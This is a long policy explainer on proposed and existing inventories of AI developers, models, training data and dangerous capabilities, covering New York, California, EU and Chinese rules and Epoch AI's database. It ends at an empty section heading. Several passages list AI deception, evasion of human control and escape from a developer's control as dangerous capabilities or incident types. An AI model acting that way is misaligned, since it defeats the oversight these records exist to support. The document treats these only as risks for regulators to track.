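# Inventories of which AI developers hold which models, training data and dangerous capabilities

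## What such an inventory is and why it has been proposed

An inventory of AI models is a standardised record of which models each of several developers holds, what data those models were trained on, and which dangerous capabilities they have or lack. No complete inventory appears to exist. Researchers in law and AI policy have been proposing versions since 2023, usually called "registries", which would also legally require developers to enrol.

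The case for an inventory is easiest to see in an emergency. If a commercial chatbot were found to have coached someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen, an official would want to know which other companies have a model that can do the same, and what data each of them trained it on. She could not look this up anywhere. New York's law provides for a register of large developers and the EU's for a list of the most powerful models, but being listed on either does not show what a model can do. Asking the companies one at a time would be slow, and no single company could answer for the rest. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly pointed out in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that developers know what they themselves are building and can only guess about their peers.

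### The basic terms

Current AI models are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, according to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Holding a model means having a copy of its weights, because anyone who has them can run the model, and can adapt it with a little further training, without paying for the original work.

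A training corpus is the data that a developer trains a model on. Developers measure a language model's corpus in tokens, which are words or parts of words; GPT-3's corpus had 499 billion. Some training data comes from public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The rest comes from scrapes that companies keep private or from sources unknown outside the company.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations a second needs a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold for reporting to the government at that figure, and the New York and California laws use it to define a frontier model, meaning a highly capable general one. Regulators like compute because developers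 can calculate it from their hardware and running time. However, it is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP would take roughly a sixth to an eighth of that two years later. Developers also adjust a model after the main training run. This fine-tuning uses little compute but can change the model's behaviour a great deal. It turned GPT-3, which completed text, into ChatGPT, which holds a conversation.

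None of these figures shows what a model can do. That requires an evaluation, a test meant to show whether the model has a given capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for dangerous capabilities, in which testers define an unwanted behaviour and then try to draw it out, often by red-teaming, which means attacking the model as a determined adversary would. Drawing out the behaviour is called elicitation, and it includes the prompts, software tools, extra training and computing budget that the testers use. Weak elicitation can miss a capability, so a "no" in an inventory may mean that the model lacks the capability, or only that the testers did not try very hard to find it.

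A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm. Examples from Anderljung and colleagues include enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. They count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could already do without it. A capability threshold is the level at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The scale of risk that Anderljung and colleagues describe suggests what such levels might be. An assistant that can help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogen variants would escape them, might be released under strict safeguards. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture unaided, they would have the developer withhold it, secure it against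 theft and consider deleting it.

### Developers, models and capabilities

Discussions of AI registries tend to conflate three kinds of record. A list of developers gives names and addresses so that officials know whom to contact. A list of models shows which systems each developer has. A record of capabilities contains the evidence about what each system can do.

The parts of such an inventory differ enormously in difficulty. A clerk can maintain a list of developers. A list of models needs a rule about what counts as one model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and McKernon and colleagues put the number under that name at fifty or more by 2024. A list of developers would cover all of them with a single entry. A record of capabilities needs reliable tests, which the field is still working out. The official with the pathogen case needs all three, because a test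 result is useful to her only if she can identify the version tested and its owner. She also needs the training data.

### Registration and licensing

Registration lets a developer proceed once it has filed information, whereas licensing makes it wait until an authority is satisfied that it meets some standard. McKernon and colleagues also distinguish both from mandatory standards, which bind everyone in an industry, though an agency might enforce them only after a product is on sale, as often happens with food or cars. They want a registry without licences or standards, because they think both suit mature industries where people understand the risks and know how to reduce them.

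Anderljung and colleagues are more open to licences. They consider requiring a developer to get one before releasing a model widely, or before developing it at all, since its weights can be stolen and the company can use it internally before release. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023.

The distinction between registration and licensing weakens once the law forbids people to use an unregistered model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would require commercial buyers to verify a model's registration, possibly every time their software calls on it. The government could then quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. This would give the government much of the power a licensing authority has after a model's release, but not the power to block the release.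 Hadfield would allow suspension if "significant enough risks" come to light, but someone would still have to define that threshold.

### How the proposal developed

Anderljung and colleagues made the general argument that a regulator needs to know who is building what, because a model can develop dangerous capabilities its developer did not expect, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models can spread quickly. They therefore made registration and reporting one of three building blocks of regulation, along with a process for setting safety standards and a means of enforcing them.

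Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry in July 2023. It would cover models near and slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and data files. A developer that made a deceptive or inadequate filing would at least lose its registration, and nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model. A bank buying an AI service would ask for proof of registration, much as it asks a business customer for proof that the business exists. Hadfield and colleagues expected most companies to comply, and thought those that evaded such a light requirement would deserve a closer look. Identifying those companies would require a way to detect unregistered models, which the registry would not provide.

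*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing evidence of dangerous capabilities with other developers and independent experts as well as governments, so that one company could adjust its precautions in response to another's discovery. Details of training runs, including how a developer collected and filtered its data, would go only to governments.

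McKernon and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for a registry. They want it to help governments monitor frontier models and their risks, identify the models a rule applies to, gather facts for new rules, and build their own technical expertise. As precedents, they cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which records who handles certain dangerous substances, the EU's REACH register of chemicals made or imported above a tonne a year, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's registry of products containing nuclear material.

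Developers would file an entry for each model before releasing it to the public and check the entry twice a year. The entry would identify the developer and give the model's size, its training compute, an outline of its architecture (how the network is put together) and general facts about the hardware. It would show how much of the model is open to the public and how the developer protects the rest. It would also describe what the model does, how it is monitored after release, its training data, and the results of any evaluations the developer had run.

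The blueprint covers training data and dangerous capabilities less fully than it appears to. McKernon and colleagues would not require developers to run any particular test, because they judged the science of evaluation too immature. Their summary lists the provenance of training data among the fields, but their detailed recommendation leaves out sources and copyright status at first, because companies guard this information closely and would oppose a registry that required it. Developers would report the number of tokens, to within 5%, and select categories such as text, images or biological data.

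Suppose the official puts her question to that registry, where five companies have registered models and two of them happen to have tested for help with pathogens. She gets an answer for only those two. She also learns which of the five ticked the box for biological material in their training data and how many tokens each used in total, but not which papers or gene sequences were in the corpus. Hadfield asks for somewhat more, including the sources of the data, but she would not require tests either.

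Hadfield's essay, written for the journal *PNAS*, also places the idea in a longer history of state records. States recorded land and imposed surnames in order to tax, and they register companies so that people can sue them. She uses the scholar James Scott's word "legibility" for what a government gains this way. She treats registration as infrastructure, and legislators can later build safety rules on it or find that they do not need them. She would therefore set the threshold for entry just above the largest model already available, because officials lack knowledge of larger models. She does not claim that danger begins at that size.

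Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, is an author of all five of these works, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among five separate groups would. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 design, is also an author of the main scholarly critique.

### The case against

McKernon and colleagues, who propose a registry, acknowledge three risks. The registry would hold trade secrets and hazardous know-how, excessive reporting could burden both developers and the agency, and without penalties, entries might be inaccurate.

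Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) go further in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, arguing that the criteria for registration may not track risk, that agencies would struggle with volume, evasion and coordination, and that registration could undermine independent evaluation. Their leading example is bioweapons. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that students with no scientific training had used chatbots to obtain, in an hour, the names of potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If chatbots add so little, rules aimed at them may miss the danger, which could lie in access to the materials or laboratories needed to make a pathogen. This comparison used chatbots from 2023, so it does not establish how much today's models add. It does show that an inventory entry reading "can assist with pathogens"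 means little unless it also records what a person could do without the model.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short brief on the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, states the complaint about burden most plainly. It says that licensing may fall hardest on developers with the least money, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies, and that many of these concerns extend to registration. The proposers answer that registration would apply to few companies and cover things they already know. Hadfield adds that a company building something so novel ought to keep such records for its own sake.

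That answer holds up for the largest developers. If a filing took five people a full year, at $200,000 each, it would cost $1 million. Hadfield puts the cost of training a frontier model in the tens of millions of dollars, and $1 million is 5% of a $20 million training run. But McKernon and colleagues also suggest a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on data from sensitive fields such as biology. If cost falls in proportion to compute, a model at that threshold would cost tens of thousands of dollars to train, and the same filing would cost many times more than the model. The developer might well be a university group. A much shorter form for small specialised models would solve most of this problem.

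The fear that registration is a first step towards licensing is better founded than the replies to it admit. McKernon and colleagues deny that they intend a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing systems, government audits and mandatory off-switches among the things a registry could make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundational step for any country that later wants licences. The better reply is that each of those measures would still need its own decision, taken with more information than governments have now. People who are convinced that licensing frontier models would be a mistake are right that registration makes it easier, but registration would also help those who are undecided to judge whether licensing is needed. Stanford HAI, one of the critics, also accepts that only a few private actors know the risks, and advises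 governments to improve their own understanding before they regulate. It prefers adverse-event reports, together with outside audits under government oversight. However, adverse-event reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and officials also need to know about models that have not yet caused any trouble.

The objection that a registry could give false assurance is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues warn that shallow audits can make people feel safer than they are, and McKernon and colleagues see the same danger in insensitive tests, which they call "safety-washing". The risk is greater for a registry that requires no tests. Yet McKernon and colleagues recommend a stamp or logo that developers could display to help buyers check that a model is registered. Many customers would mistake it for a safety mark, though it would show only that the developer had registered the model.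 A searchable list of registration numbers, which they also propose, would let buyers check registration without such a logo. They also recommend fines set as a share of annual turnover, which should discourage false filings but would not address honest entries based on weak tests.

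## What governments and outside researchers already record

### New York's register of developers

New York has turned part of the registry idea into law. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect. The state opened an online portal for them on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body inside the state's financial regulator. In September, the radio station WRFA reported DIGIT's first full-time hire, a deputy director for the Act, with more staff due over the following weeks and months.

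A "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The term covers a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists what the statement must contain: the company's identity, every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and each office in the state, a list of owners, and three contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only holders of 50% or more, so a company without such a holder names no owners.

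None of these required fields concerns a model, so a developer can complete the statement without mentioning what it has trained, what data it used or what its tests found. Oddly, the developer must still renew the statement whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes, and DIGIT might be unable to tell from the renewed statement which model changed owners.

DIGIT may be able to fix this itself. The section allows it to prescribe the form and require further information, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the amended Act as giving it broad power to make rules (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). If DIGIT required each company to name its frontier models, and perhaps to give their training compute, its list of developers would become a rough list of models. Developers could more easily contest a demand for test results,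 since another part of the Act covers those.

The state will publish the list of companies that have filed, but not their contact details, which would be the most useful part for the official with the pathogen case. If she could get them from DIGIT, she would have someone to call at each large developer. The section makes the main contact responsible for "receiving inquiries" from government bodies, but it does not require the company to reply or set a deadline for replying. The directory would still save her a day or two in an emergency.

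The penalties for staying off the register are light. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. Over a full year that is $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires. A disclosure statement arguably counts as such a document, and the Act expressly makes the daily penalty additional to any other. It is unclear how the state would use these powers against a company that does not register. The Paypers (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to give details. Unlike Hadfield's rule, the Act does not require commercial buyers to verify a model's registration.

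The way DIGIT is funded may help more than the fines. Registered developers share the cost of running it, so each pays more when a company stays off the list. That company's competitors therefore have a small financial reason to point out that it is missing.

### New York's transparency reports

Every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish information about its models in a separate transparency report on its website by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the Act in early 2026, lists the contents: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its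 assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

The report does not have to give the model's size, its training compute or anything about its training data. A reader can learn that a model produces text and images in forty languages without finding out whether it was trained on a database of viral genomes.

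The capability information is also narrower than it looks, because the Act asks about risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
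- a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

If a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, but its developer has put a strong filter in front of it, the developer may conclude that the risk is low. A short summary of that conclusion could leave out how capable the model is without the filter, which is what matters if someone steals the weights.

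The definition addresses Guha and colleagues' complaint about chatbots and bioweapons by excluding risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside an AI model. This baseline is sensible, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and two companies could easily disagree on what is "substantially similar".

The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. So a developer would probably not be penalized for honestly reporting a weak test.

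Each developer publishes its reports on its own website and may include them in longer documents such as system cards (the technical reports that usually accompany new models). Nobody has to keep an index. If ten developers each released four new or substantially modified models in a year, there would be forty reports across ten websites. A reader could use DIGIT's published list to see which large developers' websites to search. The list would not cover the smaller frontier developers, which publish reports but do not register.

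Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours, giving the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. From 2028, DIGIT will produce an annual report on these incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated. A reader could learn that several models had deceived their developers in dangerous ways, but not which models.

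Alongside the portal, Governor Kathy Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports a staff of more than eighty scientists, with computing power from Empire AI, the state's $500 million public-private partnership. The centre's results could supply part of the capability record independently of developers, at least for models the public can use. Engadget notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

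### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, a year before New York's law. It requires developers of frontier models to publish transparency reports, and large developers to publish safety frameworks as well. The two states require identical reports and frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and they share a definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can write one document for both. New York's transparency reports will therefore give the public almost no information about released models beyond what California already requires, and New York's main addition to the record is the list of developers.

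SB 53 has no such register. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, while New York allows three. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which matters for an inventory because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report leaves something out. California has less room than New York to improve its record because, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out, SB 53 gives the responsible agency no broad power to make rules. Adding a question about training data would therefore probably take a new statute.

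Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent audits of safety compliance. The audits could make the published documents more trustworthy, but they would not add much to the inventory unless the auditors examined things the documents leave out, such as the contents of the training data.

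### Federal reporting and federal pre-emption

For about fifteen months, the US government imposed a reporting duty that went further than any of these state laws. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make companies report to the Department of Commerce. Companies developing, or intending to develop, a model above the order's threshold had to describe their training activities and how they secured them. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether the model made it easier to acquire biological weapons or to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

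The order came close to creating an inventory of models and dangerous capabilities. It required companies to report their plans as well as their finished models, and to say who possessed the weights. It did not require them to describe their training data, although it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reports went to the government and were never made public.

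In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. An executive order is a weak basis for a record that becomes more valuable with each year of entries, because the next president can revoke the order.

The Trump administration has also sought to pre-empt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous ones. The president's later policy framework called for pre-emption, including of state laws on AI development, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the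 New York and California statutes could be prime targets.

However, an executive order has less power to pre-empt state law than an act of Congress. In late October 2026, Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while Trump warned the states not to. New York nonetheless opened its portal twelve days later, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Pre-emption remains a risk to the state records but so far has not removed them.

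### The European Union's notifications and list

The EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put models on the market, to notify the European Commission of each general-purpose model that meets the Act's compute condition for "systemic risk", its category for the most powerful models. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must do this within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of knowing that it will. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run is over. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an account of its training compute.

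A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. New York's register depends on companies coming forward, but the Commission can add a model that nobody reported, if it finds out that the model exists.

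Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. Its page on the article, which shows the law's text as of 27 July 2026, links to guidelines on who must comply but not to a list. An unofficial website claims that the Commission designated three models in May 2026. Without confirmation from the Commission, that claim is not enough to establish that any particular model is on the list.

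Even if published on time, the list would be incomplete at first. The European Commission stated, in answers written before the amendments of July 2026, that the Act does not apply until 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. Article 52 also does not specify what an entry must contain, so the Commission could meet its duty by listing only names. Readers would then know that each model counts as a systemic risk, but not whether the concern is biology, hacking or simply the size of the training run.

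### What European regulators can see

Files that the public does not see contain much more detail. In July 2025 the Commission received a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign its transparency chapter complete a Model Documentation Form for each model. The form covers the provider and the model's name, release dates, architecture, size, distribution methods and training process, as well as the computing power and energy used in training.

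In the form's substantial section on data, the company describes the types of data it used, where the data came from, how it obtained and selected them, how much there was, and how it screened for unsuitable material. This is far more than McKernon and colleagues ask for in their proposed registry. Companies have accepted such questions, but with limits on who sees the answers. The company keeps the form itself and gives the relevant parts to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, when the office asks. Businesses that build on the model receive a shorter selection. The public gets a separate summary of the training content, which the Act requires whether or not a company signs the Code.

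The Code's safety and security chapter covers dangerous capabilities and applies to models with systemic risk. Before a signatory puts such a model on the market, it sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report describes the model, the risks the company identified, how it evaluated them, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for releasing the model. Unlike the documentation form, the report goes to the AI Office without a request.

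Together, the notifications, forms and reports cover all three parts of an inventory, and the AI Office could probably assemble one for the companies that signed the Code. It would have to request the forms and reconcile evaluations that each company designed for itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but it can show this in another way, which makes its filings harder to compare with the others.

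The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

### China's filings

China has run compulsory filing systems for longer than any Western government, and its systems hold far more entries. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. They give their name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment of its security. The regulator publishes basic details such as the algorithm's name, the company, the product that uses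 it and a filing number. Fines are small, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, but the regulator can also suspend parts of a service.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. Many of these services are applications for a single industry, and several can run on the same underlying model, so the count is a poor measure of how many frontier models China has.

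This system involves closer checks of training data than New York's or California's. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies draw at least 4,000 items at random from the corpus for people to inspect, and at least 96% must pass. If a company finds that more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, it should not use that source. Companies then test the model on a sample of questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of its answers must pass.

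The standard's test results are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, because most of the 31 risks it lists concern content, such as subverting state power, discrimination, infringing copyright and disclosing personal information. A model could pass every test and still be very good at helping someone design a pathogen, or fail because of what it wrote about politics and be of no use to a weapons maker. The regulator keeps the assessments, and the published list shows only which services passed.

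China's system is officially a filing requirement, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept its assessment before it launches, which makes the system a licence in the sense that Anderljung and colleagues discuss. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a light registry without safety standards can work. It does show that a state can process hundreds of filings on generative AI when the fields are uniform and companies cannot launch without filing.

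### Epoch AI's model database

The broadest record of models comes from outside government. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of more than 3,000 machine-learning models going back to 1950. Epoch's staff, not the developers, compile the entries from papers, announcements and technical reports. They record each model's developer, publication date, number of parameters, training data and its size, hardware, training compute and whether the weights are available for download. They give most attention to "notable" models, those that advanced the state of the art, were widely cited or used, cost a great deal to train, or have historical importance.

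Developers often do not state their training compute, so Epoch estimates it. For a standard language model the usual method multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The full corpus had 499 billion tokens, but OpenAI did not train on all of it, so using that figure would overestimate the compute by about two-thirds. Anyone estimating compute from a registry that recorded only dataset size could make the same mistake.

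When a company discloses neither a model's parameter count nor its number of training tokens, Epoch estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or from the model's performance. These estimates are much rougher. If an entry of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, a range that includes New York's threshold. Epoch's database is very good for tracking trends across the field, but it is weaker evidence that a particular company has crossed a legal threshold, and weakest for the secretive developers a regulator would most want to check.

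Epoch's entries on training data give a dataset's name and size if someone has published them, which is rare for recent commercial models. Epoch also collects test scores, mostly on mathematics, programming and general reasoning. These scores do not measure how much a model can help with weapons, but they indicate which models are strong overall, and a regulator might use them to decide which models to examine first.

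### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index records what companies disclose. A team led from Stanford University scores major developers against 100 yes-or-no indicators on topics such as training data sources, training compute, risk evaluations and monitoring after release. A company gets a point for each item it makes public in enough detail. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched public documents. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, which made some information public for the first time. For the 2025 edition they accepted company reports and compiled the information themselves for developers that sent none.

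The average score was 37 out of 100 for ten companies in 2023, 58 for fourteen in May 2024, and about 40 for thirteen in December 2025. IBM had the highest score in the latest edition, 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36.

The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the decline. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators, made some of them more demanding, and scored several companies, including xAI, for the first time. Scores had risen in 2024 because the companies had agreed to take part and could add disclosures before the final scores. Some of the decline is probably real, because several companies that took part in 2024 sent no report in 2025. The most consistent finding, across all three editions, is that companies disclose little about their training data. In 2025 they were also especially opaque about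 training compute.

A company earns a point on the Index for answering a question, whatever the answer is. A developer that published alarming results from a biological weapons test would score higher than one that ran the same test and kept the results private. For an inventory, the Index is most useful for showing which fields companies will fill in voluntarily and which they will leave blank unless a law requires an answer. The only penalty for leaving them blank is a low score, which the lowest-scoring companies seem willing to accept.

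### The records side by side

These records would be hard to combine because they do not share a unit or an identifier. New York lists companies, the EU classifies models, China's filings cover services, and Epoch lists models under the names their developers announced. The same model could appear under a company's name in New York's records, under its own name in the EU's, and without a name in a confidential file. The table shows what each record contains on the three questions an inventory has to answer.

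| Record | Who holds which model | What training data | Which dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's register | Large developers and their owners; no models required | Empty | Empty |
| Transparency reports (New York, California) | Each deployed frontier model, on its developer's website | Empty | Summaries of the developer's own risk assessments |
| EU list under Article 52(6) | Models with systemic risk; publication unconfirmed | Empty | Empty, apart from the classification itself |
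| EU Code of Practice documents | Developer, model, size and compute; confidential | Types, sources and amounts; confidential, beside a public summary | Risk evaluations; confidential |
| China's generative AI filings | Companies and services; public | Security checks on the corpus; confidential | Empty; the tests mostly concern content |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training activities and holders of weights; confidential | Empty | Red-team results; confidential |
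| Epoch AI's database | Models and developers, with estimated compute; public | Name and size, where published | Empty; general test scores only |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Thirteen companies in 2025; public | Whether the company discloses it | Whether the company discloses its evaluations |

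## Which developers and models get an entry

Every inventory needs rules for which models developers must register and when two versions count as one model. A bad rule for either can leave out a dangerous model or list it among hundreds of entries that nobody has time to read.

### Training compute as the trigger

The New York, California and EU laws all select models mainly by training compute. The usual estimate is the formula that gave the figure for GPT-3, with C for compute, N for parameters and D for training tokens:

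C ≈ 6ND

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of New York's 10^26. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach New York's threshold. The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. For the many recent models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters used.

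A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, or any other that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a developer that honestly estimated 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and notified nobody because this was below the threshold, could have used 1.2 × 10^25.

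The best argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The Commission expects developers to do so before they start the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which gives a model its general abilities. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for that run, which happens before anyone can test the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) write in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with capability and risk and that outsiders can verify it. They consider it the most suitable measure at present for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

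Outsiders can verify a model's training compute if they have the developer's records or its cloud provider's bills. The public has much less evidence. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out. When Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from test scores on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch thought Anthropic had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a range that includes New York's threshold. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, so the public cannot check whether those models meet the compute threshold.

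Even the number of models above the EU's threshold causes confusion. The website Tech Jacks Solutions puts it at 12 and attributes the figure to Epoch in April 2026, but Epoch's own list already had almost three times as many models in 2025. The 12 may be a count of developers rather than models.

If the thresholds stay the same, the number of entries will grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either handle many more models or raise their thresholds. A shorter form for models well behind the frontier would be safer than a higher threshold, because a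 model does not become less dangerous when better ones appear.

### What compute misses

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Cohere develops models and has a stake in the rules, but it is right that compute can be a misleading measure of risk.

Small biological models are the clearest example of potentially dangerous models that a compute threshold can miss. Epoch looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. A model that designs proteins or predicts how a virus will mutate could be very dangerous even if its training compute is a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Even with more compute, it might fall outside the EU's rules, because the Commission counts a model as general-purpose only if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's examples of models that do not qualify include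 a chess model and a weather model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that only designs proteins would presumably not qualify either.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates another gap. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model toward the smaller one's total, but it does count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by a 400-billion-parameter model. Training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the one trillion tokens takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold, however much the small model learned from the large one. If the large model wrote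 ten times as much text and the developer kept only a tenth of it, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still just under the threshold.

Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. This extra compute doesn't count as training, but it makes training compute harder to infer from performance, so Epoch did not use test scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3.

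Newer models do not always use more training compute than older ones. Epoch judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. In mid-2025, Epoch roughly estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both are right, GPT-5 falls below New York's threshold.

### Revenue and capability triggers

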